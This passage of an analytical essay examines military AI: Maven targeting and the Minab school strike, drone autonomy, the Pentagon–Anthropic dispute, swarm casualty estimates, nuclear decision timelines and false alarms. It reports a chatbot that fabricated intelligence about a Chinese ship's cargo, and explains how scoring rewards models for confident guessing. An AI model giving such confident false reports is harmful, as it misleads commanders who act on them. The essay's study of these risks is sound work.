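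A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but an officer could have had longer for each because many people work at once and many of the sites had been on the list for years. These counts don't include the time each reviewer spent on each target, which would be more informative. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that this makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

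Some of the speed comes from needing fewer people. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) describes a case study by a Georgetown University center in which an Army corps using AI directed artillery as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history, with 2,000 fewer service members. But a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

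Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Image recognition has improved since then, so Maven is probably more accurate now.

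Better target recognition might not reduce civilian deaths, because the military might use it to strike more often. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since a campaign can intensify for other reasons. But it is evidence against the common claim that AI has already made strikes more precise.

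### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while teachers were trying to send the children home. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. An Iranian prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in April, down from an earlier 168. Boys and girls studied on separate floors, and most of the students on the prosecutor's list were boys, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

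The building once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, reports that it became physically separate between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the military's target database, still labeled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from that label without checking it against current images.

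The military had at least two chances to catch the mistake. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, says this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. Just before the war, according to Cohen's sources, databases carried warnings that information about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets. Those sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its own account.

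The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, an American official told the Associated Press (2026), and the first two stages of the damage review pointed to American responsibility within a week. An outside general submitted an investigation report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the review. One official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, but other sources said both could have been done at the same time. The Pentagon still had not released its findings in late November.

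In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door. It also found that American forces had acted recklessly, Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports. These findings are compatible with the reports about old data, since the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, but the planners had failed to find out what it was. The law of war requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence breached that duty.

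It is less clear whether AI was to blame. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered intelligence and built the target list. They think AI would probably have avoided this error, because comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, would have revealed the school. The school appeared in Iranian business listings. But O'Connor notes that press reports citing American officials list overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Defense One argues that Maven let the process run faster than people could check it.

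No public evidence shows that an AI program nominated the school. The documented failures are an old label in a database, a note that never reached that database, and commanders who went ahead despite warnings. AI may have contributed indirectly by making it practical to hit a thousand targets on the first day, which increased the demand for targets ready to strike. But a fixed site beside a naval base might have been among the first targets even in a slower campaign. Without knowing how high the building ranked on the list, we can't tell whether a slower pace would have saved it.

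The strike is weaker evidence for the first premise than it seems, because AI didn't take control from the commanders. They had the authority to wait, and they skipped an available check on their information. If Cohen's sources are right, they also had warnings that the information was unreliable. Armed forces that regularly skip such checks to keep up with their software could still lose control.

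Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", no matter who or what made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing practice would repeat those assumptions faster. Software could also help challenge them. Some targeting experts want automatic checks against public maps, which would flag a site like the one in Minab for a person to review. Lewis says militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

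### What armed drones do by themselves

Maven works mostly before a weapon launches. Drones can also carry software on board, and reports about "AI drones" often don't distinguish between navigation, terminal guidance and target selection.

Navigation software guides a drone to the right area. When jamming blocks satellite positioning, the drone can find its position by comparing the ground below with a stored map. This barely changes who controls the use of force, because a person has still chosen the destination and the target.

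Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of an attack. The operator picks out a vehicle on the video feed, and the software tracks it and steers toward it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The operator still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Software can also help a human attacker aim without choosing the target. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, describe the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020. The gunman fired a remote-controlled machine gun from more than 1,000 miles away, and AI reportedly corrected for a delay of more than a second and a half.

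A drone that selects targets searches an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a target. Only this third job makes the drone an autonomous weapon system.

Both sides in Ukraine use drones in great numbers and jam each other constantly, which makes the war an obvious place to look for autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian drone makers that Livingstone interviewed say they always leave the final decision to strike to a person. One of them, Matviyuk of Aero Center, said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This gives drone makers a practical reason as well as a moral one to keep a person in charge, but the practical reason could disappear as the software improves. Manufacturers' statements are also limited evidence of what soldiers do at the front. Maas and colleagues say that drones capable of full autonomy have reportedly flown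 in the war, but that it is hard to establish whether anyone used them autonomously.

Weapons that select their own targets exist elsewhere, and some are fairly old. A 2017 survey counted 49 deployed systems that could engage targets without a human operator. Dozens of navies have automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar to attack. These targets are easier to identify than soldiers, because a radar emits a signal and few harmless objects fly toward a ship at the speed of a missile. In the best-known possible case of a drone hunting people, a 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had autonomously attacked retreating soldiers in Libya.

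An outside observer often can't tell terminal guidance from target selection. The same drone, with the same camera, may be able to do both, and the wreckage won't show whether a person approved the target. The evidence therefore doesn't support either confident claims or confident denials that weapons are already selecting their own targets in combat.

China's army is developing its own systems. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Georgetown researchers who studied thousands of the army's procurement requests and found prototypes for piloting unmanned combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets. These prototypes show what the army wants, but many military prototypes never reach troops.

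### The Pentagon's strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the American military's use of AI. In his memo, which Hiebert quotes, he called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" and for AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Hegseth also said that month that he would reject any AI model "that won't allow you to fight wars".

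Some senior officers sounded more cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must first have confidence it will direct violence only where they intend. Others in his command talked mainly about using AI for paperwork. One general told Congress that his troops had used AI during the Iran war to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so that drone operators could see it.

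By then the strategy had led to an open dispute with Anthropic, which held a $200 million defense contract and whose model, Claude, was already running on classified networks. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. It said it would not allow their use in such weapons until the models could ensure that the weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly troops by mistake. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. On February 27 it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from doing business with the company, and gave its own offices six months to remove the models. Hours later, according to reports that Hiebert cites, American forces relied on Claude in the opening attack on Iran.

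The Pentagon argues that Congress makes the laws and elected leaders command the armed forces, so a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. It also argues that commanders need to know a tool will work in the middle of a war, when there is no time to argue with the supplier over its terms. Anthropic argues that its models are not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and it accuses the government of punishing it for saying so. It points out that the Pentagon's label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

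The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that one of the government's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. It concerns the government's power over its suppliers and doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons are safe.

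The two sides may be closer on current practice than the lawsuit suggests, since Pentagon policy already requires a person to select each target. This supports the government's argument that Anthropic's condition was unnecessary, but it also supports Anthropic's case, because a contract that merely repeated existing policy would have placed little extra burden on the military. The real disagreement is about the future, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy and a binding contract would have made that harder.

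OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the designation. Its national security chief argued that the deal was safe because the military could use the models only through the cloud, and an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The restriction keeps OpenAI's models out of a drone's onboard computer, but it doesn't prevent a model in a data center from helping to draw up target lists. Most of the questions about human control in the Iran war concerned that kind of use.

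### Could drone swarms cause a global catastrophe?

So far these weapons have killed on the scale of ordinary war. The strongest claims about military AI concern killing on a much larger scale. One conventional weapon that raises this fear is the swarm, a mass of small, cheap drones that find and kill people without human direction. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, popularized the idea in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a video in which tiny drones carry explosive charges.

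Maas and colleagues examined whether such weapons could cause a global catastrophe by themselves. They define one as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. This threshold is low for their field, where others have suggested ten million deaths, so the swarm scenario could meet it more easily.

Maas and colleagues begin with terrorists, who might buy drones or take over a state's fleet by hacking it. A group could commit a massacre this way, but it would struggle to prepare a global attack unnoticed. Drones might do more damage by spreading a chemical or biological agent, in which case the death toll would depend mostly on the agent. They might also attack nuclear power plants or narrow shipping canals. Maas and colleagues doubt that attacks on such infrastructure would kill a million people, and note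 that these attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons.

States are the more serious concern because they can pay for mass production. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that a simple lethal drone might cost $100. If half of the drones succeed, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to $40 million to cover delivery. Maas and colleagues compare that with about $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads, and conclude that swarms look somewhat but not dramatically less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction.

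On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million, which many governments could afford. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If defenses stopped most of the drones and only one in twenty succeeded, the attacker would need 20 million drones, at a cost of $4 billion. If each drone also cost $1,000 instead of $200, the total would be $20 billion. A rich state could still afford that, but at that price it would have little reason to choose drones if it already had nuclear weapons.

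Production and physics are harder barriers. The smallest drones have little power, range or room for explosives, so they would be useful mainly for reconnaissance. Larger drones are more lethal but harder to make and deliver by the million. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade, compared with some five million consumer drones sold in 2020 alone. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete, since Ukraine now produces small attack drones by the million. But most of them need a pilot, and their targets are soldiers and vehicles within a few miles of the front. An attacker would still have to get millions of working drones to cities on several continents before anyone could respond.

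Maas and colleagues consider several ways around these barriers. Each drone could carry a deadlier weapon, but the supply of that weapon would then become the limit. States might expand production quickly if they expected a war with a state of similar strength; the US Navy was already discussing "super swarms" of up to a million drones in 2020. Manufacturing costs could also fall. Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risk, thinks drones would become a catastrophic danger only under demanding conditions, including extremely cheap production, weak defenses and military doctrines that favor large offensive swarms.

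They conclude that autonomous weapons could cause mass casualties in cities, perhaps on the scale of Hiroshima, but are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future. Drone production has grown since they wrote, which weakens one of their reasons but does not overturn their conclusion, because delivery and defense remain difficult and nuclear states already have more destructive weapons.

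Two exceptions deserve more attention than the sudden attack on the world's cities. Maas and colleagues mention one, the use of autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide. A government that killed its own people over several years would not need to overwhelm foreign defenses or launch millions of drones at once, and it would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. But killing within one country would fall outside their definition of a global catastrophe unless it spread. The other is a conventional drone attack that leads to nuclear war, for example by hitting a rival's missile launchers or warning radars. That would take far fewer than a million drones, and Maas and colleagues rate combining AI with nuclear weapons as a much greater catastrophic risk than swarms.

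## How AI changes the time leaders have to decide

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI-enabled warfare "will compress the time available for meaningful human judgment". At a forum in New York that November, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto said that less time would also mean fewer chances to calm a crisis, according to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. But Fausto granted that AI might identify threats more accurately. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the possibility that AI in early warning and surveillance could instead give leaders more time. This could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side intended.

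Both sides could be right, because AI can change how soon a leader learns of an attack and how soon the leader has to respond.

### Launch on warning

The deadline for responding comes mainly from launch on warning, which allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. It is meant to save missiles in silos, whose locations the enemy knows. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) points out that submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a leader has little reason to rush to launch their missiles.

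American officials have argued about the practice since it became possible. Declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019) show that Harold Brown, later defense secretary, thought in 1970 that it could make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". In 1979, William Odom, a White House aide, wanted to remove the option from the war plan. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". According to another critique from the Carter years, a president could decide in a few minutes but should not have to. The Reagan administration chose not to depend on launching early, but kept Soviet planners unsure whether it would.

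Hays writes that American policy is still deliberately ambiguous. The Pentagon prefers the term "launch under attack" and says it would check the warning against several independent sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this misleading, because nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until a warhead explodes. Russia probably has a similar posture, judging by remarks Vladimir Putin made in 2018.

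### The minutes in a missile attack

The middle column of the table follows *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying how the United States would respond to a Russian attack. The right-hand column applies the same steps to a submarine-launched missile and assumes that staff reach the president instantly. All figures are minutes after the Russian launch.

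| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the missile's heat | 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews report how confident they are | 4 | 4 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4 |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 4–5 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | No time left |
| Staff send the order and launch crews check it | 17–22 | 5–10 |
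| American missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 10–15 |
| Russian warheads arrive | 27–30 | 15 |

For a land-based missile, one estimate gives the president seven minutes to decide, from minute 10 to minute 17. Brown and Jeffrey Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, repeat an estimate of at most twelve minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best.

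Decision time can easily fall to the low figure if anything goes wrong. Warning crews have about three minutes to judge whether an alarm is real, but in two past false alarms they reportedly took eight, and their superiors relieved them of duty. An extra five minutes at that step would cut the president's decision time from seven minutes to two, unless staff made up the time later.

The seven minutes are also not equally useful, because ground radars, the second kind of sensor, don't pick up the missiles until some point between minutes 10 and 15. If their report arrives at minute 15, the president has only two minutes to decide with both kinds of evidence.

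A missile from a submarine near the coast could hit its target in as little as 10 to 15 minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). In Blair's timeline, ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the last launch from the American silos, so with a 15-minute flight the president would have to decide by minute 5, just as the briefing ended. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hair-Trigger Alert* gives a shorter time of five minutes from decision to launch for land-based missiles. That would leave five minutes to deliberate after the briefing if the flight took 15 minutes, and none if it took ten.

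The fastest submarine missiles may not threaten the silos, however. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that missiles of the time, flown on flattened paths, could reach bomber bases about as fast as the bombers could escape, but would have needed maneuvering warheads to hit hardened targets such as silos. A surprise attack from the sea might therefore aim at bombers, radars or the capital, and the president would be hurrying to give an order before being killed or cut off from the forces. Blair expected that stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines would probably escape detection until they hit.

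### How faster assessment could add minutes

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, thinks AI could make it faster to judge whether an attack is real. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he suggests that software could compare sensor data with records of earlier launches and quickly add intelligence about how ready the rival's forces are.

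If such software cut the assessment from three minutes to one, and better communications let staff reach the president in two minutes instead of five, the briefing would end at minute 5 instead of minute 10. If the deadline stayed at minute 17, the president would have twelve minutes to decide instead of seven. Hays thinks clearer warning could allow a longer conference with more people.

But all five extra minutes would come before minute 10, when the radars can first detect the missiles. Software cannot make that happen sooner, because the missiles have to rise above the horizon first. The president could use the extra minutes to find advisers or call Moscow, but would have no more time than before to act on confirmed information.

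Sending and checking the order faster would help more with this problem. If software saved two minutes there, the president could wait until minute 19, and both extra minutes would come after the radar report. But some of the steps it would speed up exist partly to slow the process down.

### How the deadline could move forward

Although AI doesn't make ballistic missiles fly faster, it could help an attacker plan cyberattacks and conventional strikes on radars and communications, forcing a president to send the order before the links failed. Suppose American software saves five minutes, so the president's briefing ends at minute 5 instead of minute 10. If the rival's improvements move the deadline from minute 17 to minute 14, the president has nine minutes to decide, two more than before either side had AI. If they move it to minute 10, the president has five minutes, two fewer than before.

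Leaders gain time only if AI saves more minutes before and during the briefing than they lose to an earlier deadline. In Blair's timeline the briefing ends at minute 10, so software could save at most ten minutes. The deadline could move by more than that, even to before the first missile is launched. The New Republic describes a doctrine called "left of launch", in which armed forces use AI to predict a nuclear launch and disable the weapons first. Leaders who expected their weapons to be disabled this way might feel they had to fire before any warning arrived.

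These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published a measurement of either effect. Shorter response times alone are also not evidence about AI. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* attributes the shorter time between detection and response to Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, neither of which depends on AI.

Whether AI gives leaders more or less time depends first on whether their state believes it has to launch before the warheads arrive. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has much less need to decide by then, so faster assessment helps it with almost no downside. The Obama administration took a small step in this direction in 2013 by telling the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. A state that depends on silos, or doubts that its leader would survive the first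 strike, loses time whenever its rival gets faster.

Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends partly on what governments do with the minutes it saves, and the history is discouraging. The early American radars gave leaders about fifteen minutes of warning of a missile attack, and satellites later gave them more. Planners used this warning to create an option to launch on warning, which leaders would have to choose before the missiles arrived. Soviet officials at first ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were too poor. According to the National Security Archive, Blair argued that it became central to Soviet strategy once the sensors improved.

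General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces in the early 1990s, said the planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". If AI added five minutes to the time for a decision, planners could leave them to the president or fill them with new procedures and options. The Cold War is only an analogy, but it is the closest historical evidence available, and it suggests that a president would have to insist on keeping the extra time.

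### A crisis that lasts for weeks

A nuclear decision can arise without a surprise attack. Shanahan notes that in some crises leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate. In a long conventional war between nuclear states, the pace of the fighting would set most deadlines, and leaders would need time to negotiate as well as to decide.

At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, one panelist argued that "decision latency", the delay before a government responds, can help prevent escalation in a crisis. Diplomats and other human channels let governments move more slowly and with more restraint. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy and his advisers, several of whom had first favored air strikes, had almost a week to debate before he announced a naval blockade.

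Suppose a government needs twelve hours to receive a proposal from its enemy, consult its allies and reply. If the armed forces need two days to plan each round of strikes, the two governments can exchange four proposals and replies between rounds. If AI cuts the planning to three hours, the armed forces can carry out four rounds in the time the government takes to answer one proposal. By then the proposal might concern a base that has since been destroyed, and the government would be under pressure to avenge people killed since the proposal arrived.

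Faster planning could also give a leader more time to decide. If planners need three hours instead of 48, the leader can negotiate for another 45 hours and still strike on the same morning. This benefit disappears if the armed forces use their new speed to strike more often.

The first day of the Iran war, with its thousand targets, is a worrying sign that AI could leave leaders less time to decide. It is good evidence that AI can speed up a conventional campaign, but it doesn't show that the strikes happened too fast for diplomacy, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

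### The argument for "decision advantage"

The Pentagon wants AI to give it what it calls a "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation and act on it before an opponent can. Its planned network of sensors and weapons is meant to work "inside adversary decision cycles", in Hays's phrase, so that American forces would make their next move before the enemy had finished responding to the last one.

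There is a serious case for using AI to help commanders understand an attack sooner. They can then wait for better information and still respond in time, while a slower commander may lose the forces needed to respond. An enemy that expects to fall behind might also decide not to start a war. Some proposed uses are meant to prevent escalation. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the Pentagon should use AI to understand how a conflict might escalate, while people keep control of launch decisions.

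An advantage in speed is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If one side needs twenty minutes for each decision and the other needs an hour, the slower side could face three moves before it answers the first. Its best opportunity may be to strike first, or it might hand decisions to junior officers or machines. Knowing this, the faster side has reason to fear an early attack and to prepare its own. Shanahan concludes that the loss of stability from significantly accelerating nuclear decisions would probably outweigh the gains.

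This reply is strongest when the slower side thinks it could lose its nuclear forces. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can take longer to decide, and would gain little by moving first. The purpose of the speed also matters, because software that finds and strikes targets sooner is a threat, while software that recognizes a false alarm sooner is not. A rival may be unable to tell which purpose a network serves, since the same network can do both.

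For nuclear decisions, this dispute rests on reasoning because there is no public example of AI shortening or lengthening one. Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture the entire American command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames essential but insufficient. They could still show whether the software gives a leader more time in a simulated attack. Officers could run the same attack with and without the software, and record when the person playing the president receives the briefing and when the staff demand an answer. The software has created time for judgment only if the interval between the two is longer when it is used.

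## False alarms and too much trust in machine output

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. This false claim came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Shanahan had warned a year earlier that AI in ordinary intelligence work could mislead leaders who didn't know it was involved, but he had no example. This incident appears to be one, although it involved a boarding party and not nuclear forces.

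### From a chatbot's answer to aircraft in the air

An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to CNN's story, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, observes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

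All four of CNN's sources said the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's paragraphs, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, credit officials examining the analyst's work.

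The story depends on four unnamed people because the military has not given its own account. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment, and Central Command did not immediately answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The chatbot's reported access to secret signals intelligence suggests it was a government system. If so, the mistake came from a tool the military had approved, not from an analyst who broke the rules by pasting secrets into a public website.

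### Was it almost a war?

Ruberry (2026) notes in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* that only one of the four sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction.

A war would have required several more steps. American forces would have had to board the ship, somebody would probably have had to resist or die, and China would have had to respond with force instead of protests and sanctions. Even then, war would have followed only if neither government found a way to stop. Each step is possible, but the two countries have been through worse incidents without going to war. In 1993, American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. US warships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port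 found none. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because planners had the wrong location for their target. In 2001, a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American spy plane.

An armed boarding in the middle of a war, with American forces already fighting nearby, would have been more provocative than the pursuit of the Yinhe. Still, The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives the more plausible estimate, that a boarding would almost certainly have caused "a significant diplomatic incident". CNN's evidence supports the claim that a chatbot's error nearly caused an armed boarding, but the claim that it nearly caused a war is one person's opinion.

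The Yinhe incident also shows that people could make almost exactly this mistake without AI. But an accusation like the one in 1993 normally takes the work of several people, whereas the chatbot let one analyst produce a finished report, apparently without anyone checking the central claim. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive. The Pentagon's general principles require AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but different organizations use different tools and safety procedures. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office meant to oversee responsible use had filled only three of its ten positions as of February 2026.

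### Why language models give confident false answers

Researchers call a fluent but invented answer a hallucination. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, and a false statement can be as likely a continuation as a true one. Further training makes the model more accurate but can also teach it to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

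Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing averages 0.2 points and is the better policy. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would average 0.2 minus 0.8, or a loss of 0.6 points, and answering "I don't know" would be better.

Intelligence work depends heavily on admitting uncertainty. A pump or a special grade of metal may have both civilian and nuclear uses, so it may be impossible to tell from a manifest which use is intended. Human analysts are trained to mark such uncertainty with phrases like "possibly" or "with low confidence". A model asked to turn rough findings into a polished report can delete these qualifiers while correcting the grammar.

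Intelligence agencies have known about this problem for years. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, suggested treating generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have real insights but also makes things up. Newer models make things up less often, but that doesn't help a commander who receives a report without knowing that AI wrote it.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

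Computers gave nuclear forces false warnings long before language models existed. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado, the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces, and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then contacted the radar stations and checked the satellite data directly. No sensor had detected any missiles, and within minutes the officers decided the attack was not real. Simulated attack data meant for tests and training had got into the live warning computers.

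Early on June 3, 1980, displays at the bomber and missile headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, different command posts had different figures, and the officers in Colorado said their sensors had detected nothing. It happened again three days later. Engineers traced the false alarms to a failing 46-cent computer chip in a device that sent messages between the headquarters. The device constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos.

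On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. It reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not check the warning against radar in time, because the missiles would not have come into radar view for several more minutes. He reported a malfunction anyway, because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He later said he had been far from certain.

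Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so the popular description of him as the man who saved the world is too strong. His decision is still instructive. The American officers were able to check the sensors behind a faulty computer. Petrov couldn't do that, so he asked whether a sane enemy would launch the attack being reported. Software trained on sensor data alone would not have made this check, because the data contained nothing about American war aims.

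Much like the Americans in 1979, the officials who stopped the boarding in 2026 went back to the material behind the report. Their job was harder in one respect, because radar can show that a reported missile isn't there, but no sensor continuously shows what is inside a ship's hold.

These cases are only partly reassuring. If officers had failed to catch a false alarm, there might have been a nuclear war, so the cases historians can study would look like successes even if people were not especially good at spotting errors.

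### How much one alarm proves

Even an excellent warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 nights without an attack. These figures are invented, and the first is probably much too high, since it implies an attack about every 27 years.

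Now imagine ten million nights. There would be attacks on 1,000 of them, and the system would detect 990. On the other 9,999,000 nights it would give 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,989 alarms in total, 990 would be real, or about 9 percent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

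After an alarm from this system, a leader should therefore consider an attack about 900 times more likely than before, but still unlikely. Someone who hears that the system is "99 percent accurate" could easily conclude that an attack is likely.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If a crisis had already raised the chance to 1 in 100, the same alarm would mean a 91 percent chance of attack. AI outside the warning system could do a lot of damage by distorting that earlier estimate. Suppose a false intelligence report convinces a president that the chance of attack tonight is 1 in 100, when it is really 1 in 10,000. After an ordinary false alarm, the president would then believe an attack was 91 percent likely, even though every part of the warning system had worked as designed.

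### Why the second alarm has to be independent

The mathematical reason for having both satellites and radars is that a second alarm of equal quality helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. The second alarm would also sound for 980 of the 990 real alarms but for only about 10 of the 9,999 false ones, so if both sounded, the chance of attack would be 99 percent.

If the second system repeats all of the first one's mistakes, the chance of attack stays at 9 percent. More realistically, the two systems share some mistakes but not others, and their independence is easily lost.

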